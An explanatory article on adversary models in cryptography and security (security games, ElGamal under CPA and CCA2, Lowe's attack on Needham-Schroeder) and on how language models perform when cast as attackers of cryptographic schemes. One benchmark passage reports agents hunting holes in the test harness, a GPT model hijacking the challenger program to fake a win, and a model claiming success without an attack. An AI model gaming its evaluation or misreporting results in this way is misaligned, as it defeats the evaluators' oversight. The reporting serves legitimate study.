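# Teaching language models to reason under explicit adversary models

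## Benign assumptions and adversary models

Cryptographers and computer security practitioners study how to build systems that withstand deliberate misuse. They judge a system against an adversary model, a statement of an opponent's goal, knowledge, access and resources. Large language models now write and review software, communication protocols and system designs. Much of that work will face hostile people once it is in use, so it matters whether a language model reasons from an adversary model or assumes that everyone involved means well.

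The benign assumption is that inputs, users and surrounding claims are honest, or at worst accidentally wrong. Programmers rarely write it down. Suppose a shop lets customers download their invoices, and a programmer writes a function that takes an invoice number and returns the matching document. The function works for customers who ask for their own invoices, but a customer who types in a neighbour's invoice number gets the neighbour's invoice. Years of honest use might never reveal the fault.

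### What an adversary model contains

A usable adversary model for the invoice function fits in a few lines. The attacker wants to read other customers' invoices, knows how the shop numbers them, has an ordinary customer account, and can send a few thousand requests from a laptop. Changing any part of the model can change whether the function is judged secure. For example, the login page already stops an attacker who has no account, and an employee who can read the database directly doesn't need the function.

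Security authors describe adversaries using slightly different sets of attributes. Paul van Oorschot's 2021 textbook chapter *Security Concepts and Principles* lists objectives, methods, capabilities, funding, and whether the attacker starts as an insider or an outsider. Bruce Schneier's *Secrets and Lies* adds how much risk an adversary will tolerate. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine-learning systems by criteria that include the attacker's goals, capabilities and access, and knowledge. Cryptographers prefer to leave the attacker's methods unspecified, since a defence that assumes one method may fail against another. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual requirement as security against arbitrary strategies within a limit on computing power.

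Someone also has to define what counts as a break. In *Security Modeling and Analysis*, Bau and Mitchell (2011) say that calling a system secure requires specifying how the system behaves, what resources and access the attackers have, and which properties the attackers must not violate. "No definition of security exists apart from the security model," they write. Their scheme also makes designs comparable, because a design that keeps a property against a stronger attacker keeps it against every weaker one. They call the attackers' resources and access the threat model. Software engineers use that term more broadly, for a document that covers one system's assets, trust boundaries and likely attackers.

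Leaving the goal vague can lead defenders to overlook some attacks. Fred Schneider (2007) objected to treating attackers as another kind of faulty component. He pointed out that methods for tolerating arbitrary component behaviour keep a system's outputs correct and timely but typically ignore confidentiality. A system could therefore tolerate every such fault and still leak its secrets.

Cryptographers have had a default assumption about the attacker's knowledge since 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six conditions for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble. By "system" he meant the tables, code books and machines; the key itself stays secret. His reason was practical. If many people hold equipment that has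 to stay secret, any engagement involving one of them could give it away. Claude Shannon later shortened the principle to "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, draws the general lesson that a secret should be small and easy to replace. He also notes that designers need not publish their method, but only treat it as public while they create it. In the shop's case, an obscure numbering scheme would be a poor substitute for checking who owns the invoice.

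Kerckhoffs also had to argue about the enemy's time and motives. He rejected the view, held by some authorities, that a field cipher need only resist three or four hours of work because orders soon lose their value. A besieged commander's report to a relieving army stays valuable for longer than a day, and once the enemy has broken one message, the enemy can immediately read every later message under the same key.

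### Two standards of success

The benign assumption and the adversary model lead to different tests of success. Let $S$ be a system and $D$ the distribution of inputs in ordinary use. The typical-case standard asks for a low failure rate on inputs from $D$:

$$\Pr_{x \leftarrow D}[\,S \text{ fails on } x\,] \le \delta$$

The worst-case standard replaces the distribution with a class $\mathcal{C}$ of adversaries, meaning everyone who fits the adversary model:

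$$\text{for every } A \in \mathcal{C}: \quad \Pr[\,A \text{ makes } S \text{ fail}\,] \le \varepsilon$$

The adversary's goal defines "fail", and knowledge, access and resources determine who belongs to $\mathcal{C}$. The remaining probability comes from random choices, such as the system's key or the adversary's guesses. A single adversary in the class who succeeds too often violates the second inequality. A large sample of ordinary inputs is therefore good evidence for the first inequality but very weak evidence for the second.

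If a program fails on one input in a billion, a user who enters a thousand random inputs a day will take about 2,700 years, on average, to encounter the failure. An attacker who knows the bad input and can submit it will succeed on the first attempt. Someone who does not know the input but can submit a million random guesses a second will find it in about 17 minutes on average. If the system limits that person to a thousand guesses a day, the average wait is again about 2,700 years.

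A similar problem occurred in 1994 with Intel's Pentium processor. The chip's division table was missing five entries, and Intel estimated that an average user would get a wrong result once in 27,000 years. Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, put the rate at one error in nine billion double-precision divisions of random numbers. Real data are not random, though. When he divided small whole numbers reduced by a millionth, a relative error of at least one in a million occurred once every 400 divisions. According to Stanford University News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*, the rate ranged from one in 40 billion to one in a few thousand. So even without an attacker, any single figure depended on a guess about $D$.

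The average error rate hardly matters when an opponent can choose the inputs. The hardware designer Tim Coe found that an affected chip gives a wrong answer for 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727, and anyone who knows that pair can produce the error at will. If a processor multiplies even one pair of numbers wrongly, cryptographic software running on it can leak a secret key, sometimes after decrypting a single well-chosen message. A speaker in the dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* argues that keeping a system out of strange states is much harder when something is searching for those states than when the system reaches them only by accident.

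Villa and colleagues apply a version of this contrast to AI systems. Their definitions use a predicate $\phi$, a yes-or-no test that accepts a result if it is correct, useful and harmless for a given prompt and context. Completeness describes behaviour without an adversary. A training procedure first builds the model from a source of data. An algorithm $B$, which can draw on the same source but has no access to the trained model, then produces a prompt and context. The system is $p$-complete if, for every efficient $B$, $\phi$ accepts the model's answer with probability at least $p$.

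Security lets an adversary $A$ into the same procedure, which becomes a security game, a defined exchange with a winning condition. Depending on the adversary model, $A$ may see the trained model, query it, plant training data, or insert text into the context. $A$ wins if $\phi$ rejects the result, although trivial wins do not count, such as training the model on a falsehood and then asking for it back. The adversary's advantage is the failure rate beyond the baseline:

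$$\mathrm{Adv}(A) = \Pr[A \text{ wins}] - (1 - p)$$

The system is secure against adversaries with a stated set of capabilities if no efficient adversary of that kind has an advantage above $\varepsilon$. With $p = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the system can fail up to 1% of the time when nobody interferes and up to 1.1% of the time under attack, and still meet the definitions.

Completeness is stricter than good performance on typical inputs, because $B$ can be any efficient algorithm, including one that always outputs the same awkward prompt. $\phi$ is a harder problem because, as Villa and colleagues concede, correctness and usefulness have no algorithmic definition for complex, multi-purpose systems. The framework is therefore only as good as the test used for $\phi$. Their adversary also attacks the AI system itself. When a model writes the invoice function, however, the developer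 who prompts it is usually honest, and the attacker comes later, through the shop's website. The code can satisfy the developer completely and still expose the invoices, and $\phi$ would detect this only if it also tested the code against that attacker.

### Caution, checklists and the security mindset

A cautious programmer might encrypt the invoice files, log every request and confirm that the invoice number is a number. These measures are sensible, but they don't stop a customer from downloading another customer's invoice. A programmer guided only by general caution can't tell which precaution the situation calls for, or when to stop adding them.

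A list of known flaws, such as the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), is more specific. This public catalogue of types of security flaw includes missing authorisation checks, so a reviewer who worked through it might well catch the invoice fault. But a list records the kinds of mistake that people have already noticed, and whether an entry matters in a particular program depends on who can reach the code and what they want from it. Van Oorschot includes checklists among the ways to build a threat model, along with diagrams and attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into alternative routes. He also notes that a defender must cover every viable way in, because an attacker needs only one.

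In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) wrote that good engineers think about how to make things work, while people with a security mindset think about how to make them fail. He and a friend once opened an ant farm that came with a card to post to the manufacturer, which would then mail the ants. His friend was surprised that ants came by post, but Schneier found it more interesting that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. He also described a University of Washington course in which Tadayoshi Kohno, later a co-author of the 2026 paper on security games, tried to teach this habit of thought. One student noticed that a car dealership had returned her car after she gave only her last name.

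Schneier's impression, for which he offered no measurements, was that cryptography and software security are far easier to teach than this way of thinking. In the comments on his essay, readers objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. One reader, Pat Cahalan, replied that engineers mostly examine unintelligent failures, such as floods and lightning strikes, whereas security professionals consider someone deliberately gaming the system. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, had made the same distinction, using a phrase from Anderson and Roger Needham. A reliable program has to run on "Murphy's computer", where things go wrong at random, and a secure one on "Satan's computer", where an intelligent opponent makes them go wrong at the worst moment.

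The mindset leads someone to ask about the last name. Deciding whether the dealership has a problem still requires an adversary model that specifies who would want the car, how they would learn the name, and what they could get away with at the desk. Writing the model down also lets a second person check it, which is hard to do with a habit.

### Four things a language model might do

To say that a language model "reasons from an adversary model" could mean any of four things. In the case of the invoice function they look like this:

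1. The model states an adversary model when asked. A developer asks who might attack the service, and the answer describes a logged-in customer who wants other people's documents.
2. The model applies an adversary model that someone supplies. The developer describes that customer, and the model writes a function that checks who owns the invoice.
3. The model adopts one unprompted. The developer asks only for a function that returns an invoice by number, and the ownership check is there anyway.
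4. The model keeps to it across tasks and wordings. The check still appears in the tenth function, after the developer rephrases the request, or when a comment in the code claims that another component has already done the checking.

Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the next. When a developer asks about attackers, the model does not have to raise the possibility of an attack itself, and it may answer fluently using only familiar textbook material. Similarly, an experimenter who asks whether a piece of code is vulnerable has told the model what to look for, so the result cannot show what the model would do if asked only to tidy the code. Schneier thought the important step was noticing the security question, which corresponds to the third item.

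Developers can change what a model does in several ways. Prompting means writing the text the model receives when it is used, including any standing instructions, and it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the parameters by training an existing model further on examples, such as requests paired with secure code. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rewards some more than others, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. The scores may come from people who rank the outputs or, for code, from automatic tests. A scaffold is the program around a model that supplies context, tools, steps and checks, for instance by letting the model open files, run tests and try again. A scaffold can also insert a written adversary model that the language model would not have produced on its own, so a result from such a set-up reflects both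 the model and the scaffold.

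## Adversaries in cryptographic security games, and models tested inside them

Cryptographers usually write an adversary model as a security game, whose rules define what counts as a break. The approach goes back to Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*. They wanted an encryption scheme in which an adversary who knows the algorithm and sees a ciphertext cannot learn anything about the plaintext, the original message. This requires more than keeping the message unreadable, since an eavesdropper who knows that a general will send either "attack" or "retreat" needs only one bit of information to tell which was sent.

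The indistinguishability game tests whether an adversary can tell which of two messages a ciphertext contains. This single test replaces checking every possible fact about a message one at a time, which nobody could do. *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1998) credits Goldwasser and Micali with showing that the test is equivalent to their broader notion of hiding all information.

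### The indistinguishability game

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt with the public key $pk$, but only the holder of the secret key $sk$ can decrypt. The game has two players: a challenger, which runs the scheme honestly, and an adversary $A$, which can be any algorithm that fits the adversary model. The security parameter $k$ sets the length of the keys.

1. Setup: the challenger generates $pk$ and $sk$ and gives $A$ the public key.
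2. Queries: $A$ encrypts whatever it likes. If the adversary model allows it, $A$ also sends ciphertexts to the challenger and receives their decryptions.
3. Challenge: $A$ submits two messages of equal length, $m_0$ and $m_1$. The challenger picks a random bit $b$ and returns an encryption of $m_b$.
4. Guess: after any further queries that the model allows, $A$ outputs a bit $b'$. It wins if $b' = b$.

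The messages must have equal length because encryption generally does not hide a message's length. $A$ chooses both, so a scheme cannot pass by hiding only the messages people usually send.

The baseline for the adversary's advantage is a coin toss, which wins half the time. Bellare and colleagues define the advantage as

$$\mathrm{Adv}(A) = 2\cdot\Pr[b' = b] - 1$$

Random guessing gives an advantage of 0 and certain success gives 1. An adversary that guesses correctly 55% of the time has an advantage of 0.1. Some authors leave out the doubling. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026), a tutorial on electronic voting, requires the probability of winning to be at most one half plus a negligible amount, which is equivalent to requiring a negligible advantage.

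A public-key scheme that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext fails this game, because $A$ can encrypt $m_0$ and compare the result with the challenge. If someone encrypts a playing card with such a scheme, an opponent can encrypt all 52 cards and look for the match. A secure scheme therefore has to use fresh randomness in every encryption, which is why Goldwasser and Micali called theirs probabilistic.

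### Negligible advantages, bounded adversaries and reductions

An adversary with unlimited time could defeat any public-key scheme by searching for the secret key that matches the public one. Definitions therefore limit the adversary's computing power. *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) proves under stated assumptions that extracting any information from a ciphertext is hard on average for an adversary with "polynomially bounded computational resources", meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of $k$, such as $k^3$.

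Even a bounded adversary can guess a key by luck, so the definitions also tolerate a negligible advantage. A function $\varepsilon(k)$ is negligible if it eventually falls below every inverse power of $k$:

$$\text{for every } c \ge 0 \text{ there is a } k_c \text{ such that } \varepsilon(k) \le k^{-c} \text{ for all } k \ge k_c$$

By this test, $2^{-k}$ is negligible and $k^{-10}$ is not, although both are tiny at $k = 128$ ($2^{-128}$ and $2^{-70}$). An attack that works with probability $k^{-10}$ will probably succeed at least once in $k^{10}$ independent attempts, which is still a polynomial number. If each attempt works with probability $2^{-k}$, the same number of attempts gives the adversary almost no chance of success, and that chance shrinks as the keys get longer.

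"Negligible" thus describes a trend and does not establish whether a particular key length is secure. Barthe (2026) suggests in *Formalization of Security* that concrete bounds may be more relevant in practice.

A designer cannot test a scheme against every efficient adversary, since most of the possible algorithms are ones that nobody has written. A proof by reduction deals with them all at once. The prover assumes that some adversary $A$ wins the game and builds from it a second algorithm $B$, which runs $A$ as a subroutine and solves a mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard. If the problem really is hard, $A$ cannot exist. In Barthe's account of the ideal case, the two algorithms' success probabilities and running times satisfy

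$$p_A \le p_B + \epsilon, \qquad t_B \le t_A + \delta$$

with $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ very small. Cryptographers call such a reduction tight. In a looser one, $p_B$ carries a multiplying factor. If that factor is $2^{30}$ and nobody can solve the hard problem with probability above $2^{-80}$, the proof guarantees only that the scheme's attacker succeeds with probability at most $2^{-50}$.

The guarantee depends on the assumption that the underlying problem is hard, and it covers only the game in the theorem. Barthe also describes these proofs as complex and error-prone. To limit errors, cryptographers write the games as small probabilistic programs, move from one to the next in short steps, and increasingly use software to check each step.

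### What the adversary may see and do

A passive adversary only watches. An active one also interferes, for example by altering ciphertexts or sending new ones and observing how the recipient reacts. (One tradition takes this to the limit by giving the attacker the whole network while treating the encryption itself as unbreakable; this is the Dolev-Yao attacker.) For public-key encryption, Bellare and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

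- In a chosen-plaintext attack (CPA), the adversary can encrypt messages of its choice. Anyone who has the public key can do this.
- In a non-adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack (CCA1), the adversary can also request decryptions, but only before it receives the challenge. Cryptographers nicknamed this the lunchtime attack, and Bellare and colleagues attribute its formal definition to Naor and Yung.
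- In an adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack (CCA2), which they attribute to Rackoff and Simon, the requests may continue after the challenge arrives. The adversary can ask for the decryption of anything except the challenge ciphertext itself.

That last exception can look artificial, since an attacker who could get everything else decrypted would probably not be refused the one message that matters. Bellare and colleagues answer that protocols for agreeing on session keys effectively create this situation. They also point to Daniel Bleichenbacher's finding that a popular way of using RSA encryption failed even under CCA1, which caused problems in a popular protocol. Keeler and Smyth give another example from elections, where counting encrypted votes is itself a decryption step, so someone who copies another voter's encrypted ballot and submits it may learn from the totals how that person voted.

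A security notion combines the adversary's level of access with its goal. Besides indistinguishability, Bellare and colleagues consider non-malleability. The adversary breaks non-malleability if it can turn the challenge into a different ciphertext whose plaintext is meaningfully related to the original, for example by being larger by one, even if it never learns the message. Two goals and three levels of access make six notions, and for every pair the paper either proves that one implies the other or constructs a scheme that meets one but not the other.

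One of those constructions starts with a scheme that hides messages under CCA1 and builds a new one that encrypts each message twice, first as it stands and then with every bit flipped. The recipient decrypts the first half and ignores the second. The new scheme still hides messages under CCA1, but anyone can swap the two halves to get a valid encryption of the flipped message, without making any decryption requests.

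Indistinguishability under CCA2 implies the other five notions. It implies non-malleability under CCA2 because an adversary that could produce a related ciphertext could also ask for its decryption and use the answer to identify the challenge plaintext. Bellare and colleagues took these implications as a reason to treat CCA2 as the standard meaning of chosen-ciphertext security.

Protocols with several participants need further distinctions because the adversary may control some of the participants. Keeler and Smyth describe an election with five trustees, any three of whom can decrypt together. An honest-but-curious trustee follows every instruction but studies the data she handles for clues about the votes. A malicious trustee may also send false values to spoil the count or trick the others into revealing information.

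A static adversary decides whom to corrupt before the protocol starts, while an adaptive one can decide during the protocol. Suppose a protocol publicly draws five key holders from 100 candidates, and the adversary can bribe five people. The chance that a static adversary has bribed all five key holders is about one in 75 million. An adaptive adversary can wait for the draw and then bribe the five who were chosen.

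### One ElGamal ciphertext under two adversary models

The ElGamal encryption scheme shows how much can depend on the level of access. It works with remainders after division by a prime $p$ and with the powers of a number $g$. The recipient picks a secret key $x$ and publishes $pk = g^x \bmod p$. To encrypt $m$, the sender picks a random $r$ and computes

$$(c_1, c_2) = (g^r \bmod p,\; m\cdot pk^r \bmod p)$$

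The recipient recovers $m$ by dividing $c_2$ by $c_1^x$, since both $pk^r$ and $c_1^x$ equal $g^{xr}$.

Take $p = 23$ and $g = 2$. The powers of 2 repeat after 11 steps, because $2^{11} = 2048$ leaves a remainder of 1. With secret key $x = 6$, the public key is $2^6 = 64$, which leaves 18. The sender encrypts the message 3 with $r = 3$:

$$c_1 = 2^3 = 8, \qquad c_2 = 3 \cdot 18^3 = 3 \cdot 13 = 39 \equiv 16 \pmod{23}$$

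To decrypt $(8, 16)$, the recipient computes $8^6 \equiv 13$. Dividing by 13 is the same as multiplying by 16, because $13 \cdot 16 = 208$ leaves a remainder of 1. The result is $16 \cdot 16 = 256$, which leaves a remainder of 3, the original message.

The message has to be one of the 11 powers of 2 modulo 23. The number 3 qualifies because $2^8 = 256 \equiv 3 \pmod{23}$, but 5 does not. If the sender encrypted 5, $c_2$ would also fall outside the set of powers, and an eavesdropper could tell that ciphertext from an encryption of 3. Real systems use enormous groups, because with numbers this small an eavesdropper could find the secret key by trying 11 values.

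Suppose someone who doesn't know the key doubles the second part. Twice 16 is 32, which leaves 9, so the new ciphertext is $(8, 9)$. It decrypts to $9 \cdot 16 = 144$, which leaves 6, twice the original message.

Under CPA this doesn't help the adversary win the indistinguishability game. The adversary can produce $(8, 9)$ and knows that it encrypts double the original message, but cannot read either message. A reduction shows that nothing else helps either, given the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption. Under this assumption, someone who sees $g^u$ and $g^v$ for random secret $u$ and $v$ cannot efficiently tell $g^{uv}$ from a random member of the group.

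The reduction is an algorithm $B$ that receives $g^u$, $g^v$ and a value $Z$, and has to decide whether $Z$ is $g^{uv}$ or random. $B$ gives $A$ the value $g^u$ as a public key, receives $m_0$ and $m_1$, picks a random bit $b$, and returns $(g^v, m_b \cdot Z)$. If $Z = g^{uv}$, this is a genuine ElGamal ciphertext, and $A$ wins with probability $\frac12 + \frac12\mathrm{Adv}(A)$. If $Z$ is random, the second part is a random group element independent of $m_b$, and $A$ wins with probability $\frac12$. $B$ answers that $Z = g^{uv}$ if $A$ wins, and that $Z$ is random otherwise. The probability that $B$ answers $Z = g^{uv}$ differs between the two cases by $\frac12\mathrm{Adv}(A)$, so a non-negligible advantage for $A$ would refute the assumption. Barthe lists several proof assistants that researchers have used to check proofs of ElGamal's security.

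Under CCA2 the adversary wins every time. Suppose it submits the messages 3 and 4 and receives $(8, 16)$. It may not ask for the decryption of $(8, 16)$, but $(8, 9)$ is a different ciphertext, so the challenger decrypts it and answers 6. The adversary halves this to learn that the encrypted message was 3, so its advantage is 1. The earlier proof doesn't apply because $B$ never knows the secret key $u$ and could not answer such a request. A lunchtime attacker can't use this attack because the challenge arrives only after the decryption requests have ended.

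The doubling does count as a break when the goal is non-malleability, and the adversary then needs no decryptions. In a sealed-bid auction, a rival who could double an unseen bid would have good reason to do so. The same property can be useful in an election. Keeler and Smyth show how officials can combine ElGamal ciphertexts to add the encrypted votes, then decrypt only the total. To decide whether ElGamal is safe to use, a developer therefore needs to know who might submit altered ciphertexts and what the recipient does with them.

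### Language models in the adversary's role

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, July 2026) tests whether language models can win games like these. Each of its 191 tasks is built around one cryptographic scheme. Most of the schemes were candidates in four public competitions through which NIST chooses cryptographic standards, so their weaknesses are real rather than planted for the test.

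The model works as an agent in an isolated computer environment, with the scheme's source code and a description of one or more games. Depending on the scheme, the games involve recovering a key, forging a message, finding two inputs with the same hash, or telling two encryptions apart. If a task offers several games, the agent chooses one. A separate program plays the challenger, holds the secrets and answers only the queries the game permits. The agent must submit a script that wins without further help, and a verifier then runs it against fresh secrets.

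In the indistinguishability games, a script must win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which random guessing does about once in 800 attempts. This threshold is much stricter than the mathematical definition, under which an adversary with an advantage of 0.1 would discredit a scheme. Such an adversary would win at least 17 rounds only about once in 200 attempts. The benchmark can therefore detect only strong attacks that run quickly, and Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that many published breaks are too slow for it.

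Tier 1 contains 49 schemes that cryptographers had already broken in practice. Tier 2 contains 142 schemes for which the researchers found no published practical attack, apart from four whose known attacks are too slow for Tier 1. They tested the Tier 2 schemes at full strength and in three weakened versions. Each agent had two hours per task, and a task counted as broken if either of two runs succeeded.

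| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2, full strength | Tier 2, hard | Tier 2, medium | Tier 2, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 8.9% | 16.9% | 23.6% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5% | 7.4% | 8.5% | 11.4% | 19.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 6.7% | 7.7% | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5% | 5.9% | 7.0% | 13.6% | 22.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.3% | 4.4% | 8.5% | 9.3% | 14.3% |

Older models did much worse on Tier 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none of the 49 schemes and Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke nine, while Claude Opus 4.6 broke 30. Fluri and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5, because those models' safeguards blocked the work.

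The Tier 1 figures probably include some attacks that the models recalled, since every break in that tier is public and the researchers could not fully separate recall from discovery. To check, they tested six models on AIMer, a signature scheme whose efficient attack was published in May 2026, after all of the models' disclosed training cutoffs. They varied the limit on how much data the agent could collect. Four of the six models recovered the secret under at least one of the three looser limits. They used simpler methods than the published one and evidently worked these out themselves. No model succeeded under the two tightest limits, and none rediscovered the published method.

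At full strength, the models together broke 14 Tier 2 schemes, but only two of the breaks came from flaws in the design itself. Ten exploited programming errors in the designers' submitted code, and two exploited gaps in a written specification. In one of the two design breaks, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently recovered the full key of SpoC, a candidate in NIST's competition for small-device cryptography. In the other, Mythos 5 broke KINDI, whose designers had published a proof of security against chosen-ciphertext attacks. The proof relied on a false lemma. Fluri and colleagues knew of no earlier report of either flaw.

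With sixteen hours per task, Mythos 5 broke 47 of the 49 Tier 1 schemes, up from 42 with two hours. In most of the newly solved tasks, it had already found the weakness in the two-hour run but ran out of time to finish the attack. Many of the other models' failures were also due to lack of time, but some happened because the model misjudged what the adversary needed and chose the wrong game, even though the adversary's options were written out. Opus 4.8 failed three tasks because it pursued a harder goal when a forgery would have been enough, and every other model managed the forgery. Haiku 4.5 often picked the hardest game available and then declared success without an attack.

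Some agents, particularly GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, attacked the benchmark itself by searching for holes in the software around the game. In an earlier version of the benchmark, a GPT model took over the program acting as challenger and faked a win that the verifier accepted. The rules excluded this, but only isolating the two programs could enforce them. Attackers on a real system also have no reason to stay within the designer's adversary model.

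Models have also found weaknesses outside benchmarks. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes improved attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Researchers found the attacks with Claude Mythos Preview, and neither affected systems in use. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They are withholding their methods.

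### Proof problems as an earlier test

Proofs are closer to a designer's work than attacks are. *AICrypto*, a benchmark first published in July 2025, includes 30 proof problems from university cryptography courses. The revised version (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 17 models, all from 2025 or earlier.

One problem concerns one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. A hardcore bit is a yes-or-no fact about the input that is as hard to guess as a coin toss for someone who has seen the output. Students have to show that no single fact works as a hardcore bit for every one-way function. Two of the five points are for constructing a counterexample function. Two more are for a reduction, in which students turn an algorithm that inverts the new function into one that inverts the old function, then calculate how often it succeeds. The last point is for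 showing that the bit is no longer hidden.

Human experts scored 94.0% on the full set. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 85.4% and o3 at its high reasoning setting 82.9%, each on the best of three attempts, while nine of the 17 models stayed below 60%. Two newer language models graded the answers using the experts' answers and marking schemes. On a sample of 306 answers, their scores correlated with human scores at 0.90. This suggests the grading can rank strong and weak models, but it is weaker evidence that the graders catch subtle mistakes. Wang and colleagues found proofs that looked correct but contained critical flaws, which they note are hard for human graders to spot as well.

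They also suspected that the models imitate the language of proofs without understanding terms such as "computationally indistinguishable". The scores don't show whether this is true, and results from models this old are weak evidence of what models available in late 2026 can prove.

### What breaking a scheme shows about designing one

CryptanalysisBench gave the agent an adversary model that people had already written. The task files specified the goals, the permitted queries and the winning conditions, and the agent only had to choose among them and find a strategy. High scores are therefore good evidence that a model can apply a supplied adversary model, at least from the attacker's side, but no evidence that it would consider whether strangers can get altered ciphertexts decrypted when asked to build a messaging service.

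The two jobs also differ in how easily other people can check the result. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that a working attack on a full scheme is easy to confirm, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. The post adds that even a software-checked proof depends heavily on the theorem's formulation, and that judging the formulation often takes human experts. The adversary model is part of that formulation. For instance, the CPA proof for ElGamal is correct, but it would mislead a developer whose server reveals what incoming ciphertexts decrypt to.

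Skill at attacking can still improve a design once someone has chosen the right game. KINDI's designers had chosen a demanding game and offered a proof, but a model playing the adversary exposed the error. Fluri and colleagues recommend using their benchmark this way, to run many automated attacks on candidate schemes before deployment. A scheme that survives has passed a harder test than ordinary use, but a later model, or the same one with more time, may still break it.

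The study offers a little evidence about how well a model designs schemes. To create many of the weakened Tier 2 schemes, the researchers asked Opus 4.8 to propose smaller parameters that would leave an attacker a specified amount of work, such as between $2^{30}$ and $2^{40}$ operations. The results were sometimes weaker than intended, with subtle faults that the researchers' automatic checks missed. Each of the five models tested won eight or nine times by exploiting such faults. Shrinking someone else's scheme is an unusual design task, and the researchers had no human-made versions for comparison. Still, Opus 4.8 introduced some of these faults while working towards an explicit security target, and it was one of the models that later exploited them as the adversary.

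## Attackers who control the network, and models that write formal descriptions and proofs

CryptanalysisBench tests one cryptographic scheme at a time. Software usually combines several schemes in a protocol, which is a fixed sequence of messages between two or more parties. A protocol can fail even if nobody breaks any of its schemes. Researchers study such failures with the Dolev-Yao attacker, which Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described in 1983.

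### What the Dolev-Yao attacker can do

Every message passes through the Dolev-Yao attacker, who can read, block, redirect or replay it. The attacker can also build new messages from anything learned so far, and encrypt or decrypt with any known key. Without the key, the attacker cannot read a ciphertext or change its contents. The model also assumes that the attacker cannot guess keys or random numbers.

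These limits hold because the model represents messages as symbolic terms, not as strings of bits. Cosler, Cremers and colleagues (2026), in *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs*, give the rule for public-key encryption in the notation of Tamarin, a program that proves properties of protocols:

$$\mathrm{adec}(\mathrm{aenc}(m, \mathrm{pk}(sk)), sk) = m$$

Decrypting with the matching secret key $sk$ returns the message $m$. No rule covers decryption with any other key, so the attacker learns nothing from trying one. The attacker also cannot double the message in an ElGamal ciphertext unless someone adds an equation that allows it. By contrast, the adversary in a computational security game can run any efficient algorithm on the actual bits.

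### The Needham-Schroeder protocol and Lowe's attack

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol meant to let two users confirm each other's identity. Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, assumes that the users already have each other's public keys, which leaves three messages. $N_A$ and $N_B$ are nonces, random numbers for use in a single session, and $\{X\}_{K_B}$ means $X$ encrypted with Bob's public key.

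1. Alice sends Bob $\{N_A, A\}_{K_B}$, which contains her nonce and her name.
2. Bob replies with $\{N_A, N_B\}_{K_A}$, which contains her nonce and his own.
3. Alice returns $\{N_B\}_{K_B}$.

The reasoning behind the design looks sound. Whoever returns $N_A$ must be Bob, because only he can open the first message, and whoever returns $N_B$ must be Alice, because only she can open his reply. *Description of the Needham Schroeder public key protocol and its attack* lists two intended guarantees: the last message comes from Alice, and only Alice and Bob know $N_B$.

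Seventeen years after publication, Lowe showed that both guarantees can fail. He allowed the intruder to be an ordinary user of the network, with a key of his own, with whom other people may want to talk. Suppose Alice opens a session with such a user, Ivan:

1. Alice sends Ivan $\{N_A, A\}_{K_I}$. This is a normal start to a session, and Ivan can read it.
2. Ivan, posing as Alice, sends Bob $\{N_A, A\}_{K_B}$.
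3. Bob replies to "Alice" with $\{N_A, N_B\}_{K_A}$. Ivan intercepts the reply but can't open it.
4. Ivan forwards the ciphertext to Alice unchanged. It has exactly the form she expects from Ivan.
5. Alice decrypts it and returns $\{N_B\}_{K_I}$, so Ivan now knows $N_B$.
6. Ivan sends Bob $\{N_B\}_{K_B}$, and Bob believes that he is talking to Alice.

Only Alice can decrypt Bob's reply, but she then sends the nonce in it to Ivan because she thinks the reply came from him. Lowe noted that earlier authors had suggested using the two nonces as shared secrets to authenticate later messages. If Bob is a bank, Ivan can therefore include both nonces in a message ordering the bank to move £1,000 from Alice's account to his own.

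Ivan must be a participant as well as control the network. If nobody opens a session with him, he never receives a message he can read, so he cannot begin this attack. The argument for the protocol therefore depended on the assumption that anyone Alice chooses to talk to will not misuse what she sends. The invoice function fails in a similar way, since its attacker is a customer with a valid account.

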